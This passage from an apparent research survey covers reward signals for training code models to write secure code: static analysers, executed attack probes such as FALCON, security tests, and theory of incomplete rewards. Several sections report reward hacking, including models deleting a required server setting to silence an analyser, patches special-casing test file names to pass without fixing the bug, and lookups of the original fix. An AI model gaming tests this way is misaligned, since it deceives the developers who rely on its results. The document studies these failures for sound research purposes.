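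False alarms do less damage when the analyser accepts a safe alternative. If a model has to give up an unusual but valid way of cleaning its input, it can switch to parameterized queries without losing anything important. This makes REAL's emphasis on catching as many flaws as possible reasonable for SQL injection. Liu and colleagues chose CodeGuru partly because it is designed to limit false alarms, and limiting them matters more in a reward that covers many kinds of program.

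The danger is greatest when the task requires what the analyser flags. In Lunghi and colleagues' version of BaxBench, each server must be set to accept connections from outside its own container, or the tests can't reach it. Semgrep has a rule against this setting. When Semgrep flagged it, the models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, even though their instructions gave the task priority over the analyser. The attacks couldn't reach those servers either, which made the servers appear more secure.

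In training, a weighted sum with α = 0.5 would not correct this mistake. It gives 0.5 both to a server that works perfectly but triggers the alert and to an unreachable server that fails every test but has a clean report. With a larger α, the unreachable server would earn more than the working one. Under the gate, the working server earns 0.5 and the unreachable one earns 0.

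## Rewards from executed attacks and security tests

A developer can run a program on a hostile input and record what happens, instead of examining the program's text. CWEval scores security this way. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) explains that a program fails CWEval's security check only if it behaves insecurely during an attack. A check like this would catch program A no matter how the model had joined the strings, and it would accept an unusual but effective way of cleaning the input.

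The hard parts are finding the attack and judging the result. A functional test has a known right answer, but a program can respond safely to an attack in several ways, such as returning nothing, raising an error or refusing the request. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) finds that reliable signals from execution are often unavailable or weak for vulnerabilities. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model whose training included reproducing known vulnerabilities, says that a check used as a reward must be accurate and deterministic and require little compute. The model's developers rejected language models as judges because their verdicts on the same input changed from run to run.

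### Security tests that reject secure code

Developers who fix a vulnerability often add a test for it, and these tests are an obvious source of rewards. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable such tests are. They collected 2,450 working solutions that coding agents wrote for 347 tasks based on past fixes. They ran two security test suites on each solution, one written by the project's developers and one written by an AI agent.

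The AI agent starts from a harm that the program must prevent, such as a stranger seeing a private page. It lists different ways an attacker might cause that harm, then writes tests that check only whether the harm occurs. A program passes whether it redirects the stranger or refuses the request. The researchers kept a test suite only if at least one of its tests failed on the vulnerable version of the project and passed on the repaired one.

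| | Developers' tests | AI-written tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable solutions rejected | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Secure solutions rejected | 16.7% | 2.8% |
| Tasks on which the suite rejected every secure solution | 33 of 183 | 4 of 183 |

When the developers' tests wrongly rejected a solution, it was usually because they required some detail of the original fix. In reinforcement learning, a test suite that rejects every secure solution to a task gives a model no reward for writing secure code on that task. The developers' tests also accepted 30 vulnerable solutions, 23 of them because a test tried only one input or one path through the code.

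The detection rates in the first row are probably too high. The researchers ran separate attacks only on the 179 solutions where the two suites disagreed. For the other 93%, they took the shared result as correct, so code with a flaw that both suites missed was counted as secure.

They used the suites to select examples for supervised fine-tuning and left reinforcement learning to future work. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters produced secure, working solutions to 4 of the 186 SusVibes tasks before fine-tuning, 9 after fine-tuning on examples selected with the developers' tests, and 11 with the AI-written tests. The difference between 9 and 11 could easily be due to chance, and the AI-written suites also covered about twice as many training tasks.

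### How FALCON separates attacking from judging

A language model that writes a complete security test must find a dangerous input and state the correct result. If it gets the result wrong, the test may fail secure programs or pass vulnerable ones. FALCON, the framework in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, splits the work between an attacker and a verifier.

1. The attacker, a language model, writes several short scripts called probes. Each one runs the code under test with a hostile input or in a hostile environment. A probe contains no expected result and no verdict.
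2. Automatic rules reject a probe if it replaces the function it is supposed to attack, or performs the dangerous operation itself. Either trick could make secure code look vulnerable.
3. The system runs the remaining probes in a sandbox and records the input, the returned value, any errors and side effects, and the chain of function calls. It discards the recording if the evidence did not come from the code under test.
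4. The verifier judges the recording. It looks for a crash caused by a memory error, then applies 21 fixed detectors, each of which looks for the visible consequence of a type of weakness. A language model can judge recordings that these rules leave unresolved. It sees the recording and the task description but not the program.
5. A single confirmed violation makes the program insecure.

In the phone-number task, a probe could pass in a hostile name containing a unique marker and record what reaches the database. Program A puts the marker in the query text, which the SQL injection detector flags, while program B passes it as a separate parameter. This check doesn't require knowing anyone's phone number.

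The rules in steps 2 and 3 rejected 11.4% of the 24,515 probes written for SusVibes tasks. FALCON also tested the verifier on CWEval's own attack inputs, for which the right verdict is known. The crash check and fixed detectors were right 97.5% of the time. Judging a program's recorded behavior is evidently easier than predicting its behavior from source code, since GPT-5.2 was right 88.0% of the time when it judged the recordings alone and 61.2% when it read the source code instead.

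That test supplied the attacks, so it doesn't measure how well FALCON finds them. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 attacked CWEval programs it had written itself. The full verifier flagged programs on 20% of tasks with one probe per task, 36% with 5 to 10 probes, and 40% with 10 to 20. When a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, was the attacker, the rate was 17% with 5 to 10 probes and did not rise with more.

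More probes also mean more chances of a false alarm. The fixed rules wrongly flag 2.3% of harmless recordings, so eight probes would flag about 17% of secure programs if the errors were independent. Errors on the same program probably overlap, which would lower that figure. Still, 97.5% accuracy on single recordings doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on whole programs.

### Rising scores without better security

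Overoptimization means continuing to improve a proxy signal after the property it stands for has stopped improving or started to decline. It can happen even without training. FALCON's developers had GPT-5.4-mini revise the programs it had written for CWEval over five rounds, using feedback from one of four signals, and kept the benchmark's own tests hidden. The table shows changes in percentage points.

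| Source of feedback | Change in programs it rates secure | Change in joint pass rate on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Language model reading the code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Language model writing complete tests | +11.8 | −1.7 |

Both language-model signals showed more progress than CodeQL by their own measures, but neither led to any actual progress. FALCON did produce a gain, though it was much smaller on whole repositories. On SusVibes, joint pass rates rose by 3 to 5 points when coding agents used FALCON, averaged over three harnesses.

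The developers used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on SecCodePLT+, with three random seeds per reward. Each reward was a weighted sum like REAL's, with equal weights for functional tests and security, and only the source of the security score varied. They compared security scores from REAL's analyser, a learned scorer called SecCodePRM, and FALCON, as well as the average of each pair. For FALCON, they used only the crash check and the fixed detectors. They evaluated the trained models with the benchmark's own functional and security tests for 164 held-out tasks, which were not used in any reward.

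| Security score | Joint pass rate, 3B | Joint pass rate, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| REAL's analyser | 38.75% | 57.13% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.46% | 54.50% |
| REAL's analyser and SecCodePRM | 38.01% | 56.89% |
| FALCON | 49.27% | 68.70% |
| FALCON and REAL's analyser | 57.25% | 70.87% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 51.95% | 77.26% |

Every policy's own training reward rose steadily, so the training curves alone would not have shown these differences. At 3B, joint pass rates eventually fell for the policies trained with only REAL's analyser or only SecCodePRM while their rewards kept rising, which is consistent with overoptimization.

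Memorization could produce a similar curve, since the models trained on the same 655 tasks 50 times and half of the reward came from functional tests. But the FALCON runs repeated the same tasks just as often and declined less. Separate held-out results for function and security would show which of the two declined.

Averaging the scores from REAL's analyser and SecCodePRM did no better than using the analyser alone. Averaging helps when two signals make different mistakes, but both of these are based on the program's text, so they may miss many of the same flaws. A program whose flaws are missed by both still gets the full security score.

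FALCON may combine well with either because its evidence is of a different kind. If two programs pass every functional test and one has a flaw that no probe exposes, FALCON alone gives both a reward of 1. When REAL's analyser finds the flaw, the combined reward gives the vulnerable program only 0.75, so training can favour the secure one. The same happens if a probe exposes a flaw that the analyser misses.

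FALCON leads REAL's analyser by 11 to 12 points at both model sizes, or about 19 of the 164 tasks at 7B. The best partner for FALCON is less clear, because the order reverses between the two sizes. The comparison also has no run with a test-only reward, so it doesn't show how much of the 68.70% came from FALCON and how much from learning to pass the functional tests.

### Why REAL's analyser beat security tests

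Yao and colleagues had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. When they replaced REAL's analyser with the security tests that came with their tasks, the trained models did worse in every comparison.

| Tasks | Model size | Pass functional tests: security tests as reward | Pass functional tests: analyser as reward | Joint pass rate: security tests as reward | Joint pass rate: analyser as reward |
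|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+ | 0.5B | 45.7% | 58.5% | 13.4% | 39.6% |
| SecCodePLT+ | 3B | 65.2% | 73.8% | 24.4% | 60.4% |
| SecCodePLT+ | 7B | 63.4% | 75.6% | 31.7% | 61.6% |
| SafeSQL | 0.5B | 45.9% | 76.5% | 38.8% | 69.4% |
| SafeSQL | 3B | 82.4% | 84.7% | 74.1% | 84.7% |
| SafeSQL | 7B | 84.7% | 85.9% | 76.5% | 85.9% |

Much of the disagreement may come from how security was graded. In these results the grader was REAL's analyser, which had also supplied the training reward for one of the two policies. The other policy could write code that withstood the attacks and still fail because the analyser didn't detect its safeguards. The FALCON comparison graded security with executed tests instead. The 3B policy trained with REAL's analyser scored 60.4% under the analyser and 38.75% under the tests, although the two experiments also used different training algorithms.

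A security test is also easier to pass with a narrow defence when it contains few attacks. SecCodePLT+ takes its security tests from *SeCodePLT* (2024), whose published example task contains two ordinary inputs and one attack. A model can earn the reward on such a task by defending against that one input. FALCON's settings call for more attacks, with five to ten probes per function. A test with a single attack can still work as a held-out check, because the model hasn't been trained on it.

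Neither explanation fully accounts for the functional pass rates, because Yao and colleagues graded both kinds of policy on the same functional tests. The policies trained on security tests scored lower on these too, by 30 points in one case. Tests that reject some secure solutions could have made learning harder, or the gap could be partly due to chance, since the table has one result per condition.

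The most direct test would be to train one policy on each of three reward sources, under identical conditions: the original security tests, FALCON's probes and REAL's analyser. Each policy would then be evaluated on all three checks and on new attacks from a stronger attacker.

Both experiments may also overstate how well the training carries over to new tasks. *SeCodePLT* describes 153 hand-written Python tasks, which a language model reworded to make up to nine variants of each. SecCodePLT+ has 819 tasks, so most of them are probably variants. If variants of one task were in both the training set and the test set, a model could do well by remembering solutions. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning on the training solutions raised the 0.5B model's functional pass rate on the test tasks from 13% to 87%, which suggests the model may have done this.

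### Missing evidence and fixed probes

FALCON distinguishes programs in which its probes found no violation from those for which no probe produced usable evidence, but its training reward gives both the same security score. The score is 0 if a probe exposes a violation and 1 otherwise, even when the verifier is uncertain or no probe reached the code. The developers chose this rule because repeated false alarms would push the model towards over-defensive code that works less well.

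Under this rule, a program can earn the security score by doing nothing. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that a program returning a constant may never reach the operation an attacker could exploit. REAL's weighted sum has the same weakness, and a gate would remove it in both cases.

The probes also stayed the same throughout training. To save time, the developers had a small model, Qwen3-8B, read the untrained model's solutions and write the probes once. With 64 tasks per round, 50 passes through the training set take about 500 rounds. In that time, a policy could learn to withstand those specific probes without learning the general defence. It could also move towards designs that the old probes don't test, and the reward would treat these as secure.

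*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with training environments that developers have hardened only against the starting policy. Some weaknesses appear only after tens of updates. FALCON's developers suggest writing new probes periodically but have not tested this in training. The held-out gains show that the models learned something general from the fixed probes, but not how much more they would have learned from new ones.

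Running the probes also takes time. With eight programs for each of 64 tasks and five to ten probes per program, each round requires 2,560 to 5,120 runs, which adds up to as many as about 2.6 million over training. An analyser reads each program only once. For a large project that takes minutes to start, this difference could determine which method is practical.

### Learning from rare successes

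SecureVibe, the training method of Wang and colleagues, applies executed tests to agents that work on whole projects. They first fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 35B on 1,648 examples of coding, planning for security risks and writing security tests. They then tried two kinds of further training, one of which was GRPO with these rewards:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No change submitted | −1 |
| The change can't be applied to the project | −0.75 |
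| Fails the functional tests | −0.5 |
| Passes only the functional tests | 0.5 |
| Passes the functional and security tests | 1 |

A program that fails the functional tests gets −0.5 even if it passes the security tests, so a program that does nothing earns no credit. The researchers also dropped any group in which all rewards were equal or none was positive.

Giving partial credit for working code means rewarding some insecure code. Suppose that one of eight programs works and is secure, four work but are insecure, and three fail the functional tests:

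| Outcome | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working and secure | 1 | 1 | +1.46 |
| Working but insecure | 4 | 0.5 | +0.56 |
| Not working | 3 | −0.5 | −1.24 |

The secure program gets the largest advantage, 1.46, but the four insecure ones together get 2.25. For these three outcomes, working but insecure code has a positive advantage whenever there are more than half as many failures as secure successes. As the model improves and failures become rare, that advantage turns negative and training starts to discourage insecure code.

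If a group of attempts at a task includes no secure success, the tests can only train the model to write working code. During training, about 30% of attempts earned the full reward on AutoBaxBench, a set of backend tasks like those in BaxBench, and about 15% did on PatchEval-Gen, a set of tasks built from past fixes. If every task were equally hard, a group of eight would contain no secure success 6% of the time at the higher rate and 27% at the lower. For groups of four, the figures would be 24% and 52%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so successes cluster on the easier ones and even more groups have none. The model had no successful attempts for one type of weakness, unsafe file uploads.

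The other kind of training was designed for such cases. The model writes a solution from the ordinary request. A second copy of the same model, the teacher, receives the request together with a detailed hint about the vulnerability. At each token of the student's solution, the teacher computes which tokens it would consider likely next, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

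$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x_{\text{hint}},y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here x is the request, x_hint is the request with the hint, y_<t is the solution up to token t, and D measures the difference between the two distributions. This method, called self-distillation, provides feedback on every token even when every attempt fails, and the finished model works without hints. Wang and colleagues combined it with the test-based reward, so their results don't isolate the effect of the hints. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the hints after seeing the security tests, which limits the method to tasks with known vulnerabilities.

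The table shows averages over three evaluation runs.

| Training | PatchEval-Gen: functional | PatchEval-Gen: joint | AutoBaxBench: functional | AutoBaxBench: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 13.3% | 33.7% | 18.5% |
| Examples | 62.0% | 12.7% | 47.7% | 32.2% |
| Examples, then test rewards | 60.7% | 14.0% | 51.0% | 33.9% |
| Examples, then hints | 60.0% | 15.3% | 46.8% | 32.9% |

Most of the improvement on AutoBaxBench came from the examples. Test rewards added 1.7 points to the joint pass rate, but the secure share of working programs fell from 68% to 67%, so the gain came from writing more working code rather than safer code. On PatchEval-Gen, the full sequence with test rewards gained less than a point over the untrained model, which is within the variation between runs. Even these gains may be overstated, because the 100 and 420 tasks in this table are the ones Wang and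 colleagues used for the second stage of training.

BaxBench and SusVibes are a better check because neither supplied training tasks. Test rewards produced the best joint pass rate on BaxBench, 6.9 points above the untrained model's. Hints worked best on SusVibes, which resembles PatchEval-Gen, where successes are rarer. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60.9% to between 63.4% and 65.0%, so general ability did not suffer.

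Some improvement extended to types of weakness that were absent from the training tasks. The counts below come from the reported percentages.

| Training | SusVibes (78 tasks): working | SusVibes: working and secure | BaxBench (140 tasks): working | BaxBench: working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 6 | 44 | 15 |
| Examples | 24 | 10 | 47 | 19 |
| Examples, then test rewards | 26 | 12 | 55 | 25 |
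| Examples, then hints | 30 | 15 | 56 | 19 |

With hints, the number of secure working solutions on SusVibes rose from 6 to 15, a statistically significant gain. The increase in working code alone would account for about five of the nine extra solutions. The rest came from a rise in the share of working solutions that were secure, from 38% to 50%. On BaxBench, hints left that share at 34%, while test rewards raised it to 45%.

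"Absent" here means that the exact CWE number did not occur in training, but some of the new types are similar to ones that did. Unsafe file uploads, for example, resemble path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder. The hint-trained model had received especially detailed hints about path traversal, and Wang and colleagues use this to explain why it handled file uploads better than the model trained on test rewards.

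## What the case shows about rewards that cover part of a goal

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who write contracts, because both must turn what they want into terms someone can implement. Several general arguments predict that whatever a contract or reward leaves out will suffer. Each argument depends on certain conditions, and code meets some of them better than others.

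### Paying for measured work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers paid this way would concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

In the economists' model, a worker puts effort t₁ into a measured task and t₂ into an unmeasured one, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). If the employer pays a bonus of α for each unit of measured work, the unmeasured effort responds as follows:

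$$\frac{dt_2}{d\alpha}=-\frac{C_{12}}{C_{11}C_{22}-C_{12}^2}$$

The subscripts denote second derivatives, and the denominator is positive. C₁₂ is positive if effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly, for example because both must fit into the same working day. A larger bonus then reduces the unmeasured effort. If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the unmeasured effort rises. If the tasks are independent, C₁₂ is zero and the unmeasured effort stays the same.

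For example, suppose the worker's cost is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂, where t₁ is measured effort and t₂ is unmeasured effort. Each extra unit of bonus adds 1.33 units of measured effort and removes 0.67 units of unmeasured effort. Suppose also that the worker does some unmeasured work without a bonus. If both kinds of work are equally valuable to the employer, the best bonus is half the value of the measured work. If the unmeasured work is worth twice as much, the best bonus is zero, even if the measurement is perfect.

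A model in training has no working day to divide between function and other properties, so the argument needs another limited resource for which they compete. Effort within an episode is a better candidate than program length, because program B is four characters shorter than program A. When Claude Sonnet 4 had to identify security risks before coding, fewer of its SusVibes programs worked, although chance may explain part of the drop.

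REAL's experiments roughly test whether security competes with function. If the two competed strongly, adding a security reward should have made fewer programs work. On SafeSQL, the security reward barely changed correctness, so competition can't explain why test-only training nearly eliminated secure code there. The 0.5B model did lose some correctness on SecCodePLT+, so a small model may have to trade some function for security.

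Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain why employers often pay a fixed wage. A worker who doesn't mind doing a certain amount of work doesn't care how it is divided among tasks, and so will divide it as the employer wishes. A home contractor on a fixed fee can therefore give some attention to careful work, but in their model any bonus for finishing on time removes that attention entirely.

A test-only reward likewise gives programs A and B the same score, but it doesn't make the model follow the user's wishes. Which one the model writes depends on its earlier training and on chance in sampling. A prompt can sometimes supply the missing preference, as the anti-slop prompt did for GPT 5.5.

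### Driving an omitted property to its minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more drastic result. It models the world as several attributes that a person values, and gives an optimizer an objective that includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so once it is used up, increasing one requires reducing another.

If the optimizer converges, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some of the resource. The optimizer could use that resource to raise an attribute in its objective, so it would not have converged yet.

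In a small example, an agent has ten minutes to divide between features and security. The value of its work to the user is the square root of the minutes spent on features plus the square root of the minutes spent on security, but the agent's objective counts only features.

| Minutes on features | Minutes on security | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
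| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Optimizing for features helps at first and then does harm. The damage is limited here because the agent can't spend less than zero minutes on security. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can exceed any given amount if two further conditions hold: an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and a sufficiently large change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable.

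The theorem requires that properties compete for a shared resource, a condition that code often fails to meet. Replacing program A with program B improves security without lowering the test score, so switching back to A frees nothing that could raise the score. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect SQL injection. It applies better where training limits an agent's time or penalizes long responses, because planning for attacks takes time and makes responses longer. Even there, it describes the end point of optimization, not how far a property falls during a finite training run.

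Kadam compared thirteen current models and found that those that solved more new programming-contest problems had far fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines (a correlation of −0.96). Efficiency was only weakly correlated with ability (0.22). If competition of this kind dominated in practice, the stronger models should have done worse on both measures. But developers may have trained those models for cleaner code as well, so the comparison doesn't prove that a test-only reward is harmless.

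Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to keep the omitted attributes fixed, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. A KL penalty does this crudely, by keeping the whole policy close to the starting model, good and bad habits included. The other is to revise the objective as circumstances change. At each point, the objective should contain the attributes with the highest sensitivity:

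$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

The sensitivity of attribute i is the value gained by spending a little more of the shared resource on it. The guarantee holds only for small changes by an optimizer that wastes nothing, so people have to reassess before the system has moved far. Working code probably has the highest sensitivity for a model that passes 13% of its tests, but a missing security term may matter more for one that passes 97%.

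### Whether a reward can be gamed, and whether training gamed it

A reward can permit harmful behavior that training never produces. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected true reward.

A test-only reward easily fails to meet this definition. Suppose programs A and B both pass the tests, but A is worth 0.2 to the user and B is worth 1, while a program that fails is worth nothing. A model that writes B 60% of the time and otherwise fails has an average value of 0.6. A model that writes A 90% of the time and otherwise fails has a higher pass rate but an average value of only 0.18.

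Adding a security term would fix this example, but any other property the reward omits could produce a new one. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every probability distribution over behavior is allowed, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. In practice, the risk therefore depends on which policies training can reach, which the theorem doesn't establish.

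*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition that suits experiments better. Reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under a base policy, but optimizing the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. If the joint pass rate is the true reward and the untrained model is the base policy, REAL's test-only training of the 7B model was reward hacking on SafeSQL, where the joint rate fell sharply, but not on SecCodePLT+, where it rose by 17.7 points.

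The second verdict depends on treating a vulnerable program as merely useless. The share of tasks with working but insecure code also rose on SecCodePLT+, from 18.9% to 49.3%. If a secure working program is worth 1 and an insecure one does harm h, the change in value per hundred tasks is

$$17.7-30.4h$$

Training helped if h is below 0.58 and did harm if h is above it. A bank and a programmer making a private prototype could reasonably reach opposite conclusions from the same experiment.

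### Three faults with different remedies

"The tests were inadequate" can mean several things, and a fix for one may do nothing for another.

| Fault | Example | How to expose it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing term | Programs A and B earn the same reward | Compare programs that differ only in the property | Measure the property and add it |
| A badly measured term | MyPy accepts the annotation `Any` everywhere | Measure the property in a different way | Improve the measurement or add an independent one |
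| Tests that accept wrong behavior | Program E looks up two stored answers | Run the program and a correct solution on new inputs | Add or repair tests |

Testing a hundred more names without quotation marks would catch program E, but program A would pass every test. Program E could still earn its full reward if a perfect injection detector were added, though the detector would catch program A. The boundaries are not always sharp, as the O'Brien example showed.

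*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often tests accept wrong behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would pass the tests without solving the problem. For each task, it received the main tests and part of the real fix. Rajan then ran the passing patches and the real fixes on the same inputs to see whether they behaved differently.

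The first version of the audit, in June 2026, reported that 14 tasks (28.6%) accepted a wrong patch. Rajan later found that the attacker had reproduced the real fix on three of them, and corrected the figure to 22.4%. A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, raised it to 57.8% with access to the fix and 32.0% without. One patch for the web framework Django set the necessary security variables only for the exact file names in the test.

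Some of the patches that behave differently may still be valid solutions. A stricter count includes only differences on inputs described in the task. By that count, the rates were 8.2% for the weaker attacker and 21.8% for the stronger one when both saw part of the fix. The rates also measure what the tests permit when a model is trying to fool them, which an ordinary model does not do.

Rajan therefore also examined solutions that developers had used for training. SWE-agent-LM-32B learned from thousands of agent trajectories selected because their patches passed the tests. Rajan checked 873 of these patches against the real fix. Of these, 19.4% gave a different answer on a case described in the task, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong. In a newer training set from Nvidia, the share judged wrong was 2.3%. No person labelled these cases. When a second model also reviewed the first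 set, the share was 6.4% if both reviewers had to agree and 10.5% if one was enough.

Some of these wrong patches were also insecure. One removed a login service's checks for an encrypted connection and an approved signature method. A functional test suite had selected that patch as an example for a model to imitate.

Adding tests automatically can make the reward worse. When Rajan had a model write tests to block the wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct solution. Training with those tests would have left correct solutions unrewarded.

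### What weak tests did during training

Zhang's experiment on MBPP included a comparison of weak and strong tests. One group of models earned reward for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra tests in MBPP+, with everything else the same. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both groups on held-out tasks.

After 400 steps, the Qwen models trained on the stronger tests were ahead of those trained on the weak tests by 0.20 percentage points (90% interval, −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had decided in advance to accept a disadvantage of less than 1.5 points. The Qwen result was well within that limit, and the two other model families also stayed within it. The weak tests had inflated the measured reward by 8.37 points, but the models trained on them were about as good at solving new problems.

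This null result is informative because Zhang fixed the margin before seeing the data. It fits the earlier finding that the wrong programs were mistakes the models already made, scattered across unrelated tasks. It doesn't show that weak tests are harmless for a large model that trains for longer or for an agent that can search for ways around them.

Longer projects leave more room for faults that tests of single features miss. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 systems to build, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. (This is a different group from the one behind SusVibes.) The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. For instance, a database might pass separate tests for joining tables and for grouping rows, then fail on a query that does both.

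Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones, so the visible score overstated how well their systems worked. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The researchers call the whole gap reward hacking, but that term is too broad. One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized answers, but a program can also fail a combined test because of an ordinary bug.

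### Side effects that few studies measure

Anyone who adds one property to a reward should also check how the others change. Kadam reviewed 628 studies, published between July 2021 and October 2026, of ways to improve generated code. Although 84% measured correctness, only 70 (11%) measured any non-functional property besides the one they were trying to improve.

The pattern is the same for training methods. Of 124 studies, 114 measured correctness and 15 measured another non-functional property. For example, a study might show that a security reward leaves test results unchanged but not measure whether the code became slower or harder to change.

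Kadam also ran a large comparison of existing methods against a simple alternative called best-of-n. A model writes several programs for a task, the system discards those that fail the public tests, and static analysers pick the remaining program with the fewest serious findings. Best-of-n requires no training or elaborate instructions.

Kadam tested 66 methods on one model, Gemma 4 31B. By simple averages, 51 beat a single sample on every measure of their target property. But on the main measure, only one beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error, and 22 were clearly worse. With 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce one or two such wins. Best-of-n used about four samples per task, while most of the training methods used one, so training could still save money for a developer who uses the model often enough.

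A separate experiment trained the same model with GRPO, rewarding a program only if it passed its tests and the analyser reported no findings. The table compares the resulting model with best-of-n at equal cost per use. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged readability and maintainability.

| Method | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Judge's score (1 to 5) | Working and secure on CWEval |
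|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, original model | 26.5 | 3.74 | 49.5% |
| Best of four, original model | 19.2 | 4.48 | 55.4% |
| Best of four, trained model | 12.9 | 4.51 | 56.2% |

Training removed a third of the remaining issues, but the small gains in the other two columns are within the margin of error. The issue counts include findings from the analysers that supplied the reward, while the judge and CWEval's tests are separate from those analysers. The 66 methods showed a similar split on security. Of the 29 aimed at security, 23 had fewer detector findings than best-of-n, but only six produced more code that was both working and secure.

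Using a model to judge quality has its own risks, such as favoring longer responses. Kadam cites research in which a reward based only on response length reproduced most of the gains from training on human preferences. Kadam found no code study that checked whether a judge's quality reward was simply favoring length.

Kadam wrote the review alone. Claude Opus 5.5 did the initial screening and extracted the data, and Kadam checked its decisions. A colleague who repeated samples of the work agreed with the model on 91.4% of titles and abstracts and 80.1% of full texts. Kadam couldn't obtain 687 of the 1,777 full texts sought. These problems could change the count of 70 studies that looked for side effects, but it would have to more than double to reach a quarter of the studies. The counts of which methods helped are less reliable, because the colleague disagreed with about a fifth of the recorded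 directions of effect.

### Rewards that developers say they use

Most of the experiments so far used small models. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the developer's own account of training Alibaba's Qwen models, gives some idea of what happens at larger scale. It describes several rewards and data filters that go beyond running tests.

For repository tasks, an agent first checks whether the instructions are clear and the tests match them. Training on the tasks that passed this check improved results on two of three SWE-bench versions and left the third about the same. A second system monitors how the model reaches its answer, and penalizes actions such as looking up the original fix online.

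| Average over three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without suspicious behavior | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with suspicious behavior | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The last row is the sum of the other two. A developer who looked only at the tests would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. But the same monitor supplied the penalty and decided which passes were clean, so part of the improvement could come from behavior the monitor misses. To limit this, the team regularly has an agent review new trajectories for tricks the monitor doesn't yet detect.

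For web pages, the reward also covers appearance, layout and ease of use. The team tried judges that assessed both the code and screenshots. One judge ranked eight models much as people did, but agreed with people on at most 41% of individual comparisons. When judges like this supplied the reward, the model learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code.

The team then built a judge that clicks through the page in a browser and scores what happens. Training with this judge produced better pages without the growth in length. The team also used the judge to select examples for fine-tuning an intermediate model, whose score in human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The judge later became part of Qwen-Max's training.

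For other work, the team learns from users' replies. It collected 125,528 sessions between its company's engineers and a coding assistant, and had a model label each reply as positive, neutral or negative. These labels could reflect some aspects of maintainability, because a programmer who returns to the code may complain about it, but they are unlikely to reflect a vulnerability that nobody notices. A fourth method uses an agent to inspect large projects and pick good ones as training examples.

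None of these four methods is designed to look for injection attacks, leaked files or code that is hard to extend. Reflection AI's account of Beam likewise describes tests, a length penalty and checks for cheating. Both companies may use other rewards that they haven't described, and other developers publish less. Published accounts therefore show that some production rewards go beyond tests, but not how many cover security, maintainability or resource use.

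### Auditing what a reward covers

A developer can find many gaps in a reward function before training. They can use it to score pairs of programs that differ in one property and check whether the better program scores higher.

The developer starts by listing the properties that matter for the intended use. The nine characteristics in ISO/IEC 25010 make a reasonable checklist. For each property, the developer then needs a set of pairs and a check that will not be used in the reward.

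| Property | Better program | Worse program | Held-out check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to injection | Program B | Program A | Attacks from a separate attacker |
| Ease of change | `LOG_WARNING` used for every line | Half the warning sent elsewhere | People make the same later change to both |
| Release of resources | `read_port` with `fclose` | `read_port` without it | Several hours of realistic traffic |
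| Efficiency on large inputs | Keeps only possible maxima | Lists every window | Memory and instruction counts on large inputs |

A reward based only on small tests gives both programs in every row the same score. REAL's combined reward scores programs A and B differently, but its security detector isn't designed to distinguish between the two programs in the ease-of-change or efficiency pairs.

For n pairs, with y⁺ the better program and y⁻ the worse one, a simple measure of coverage is

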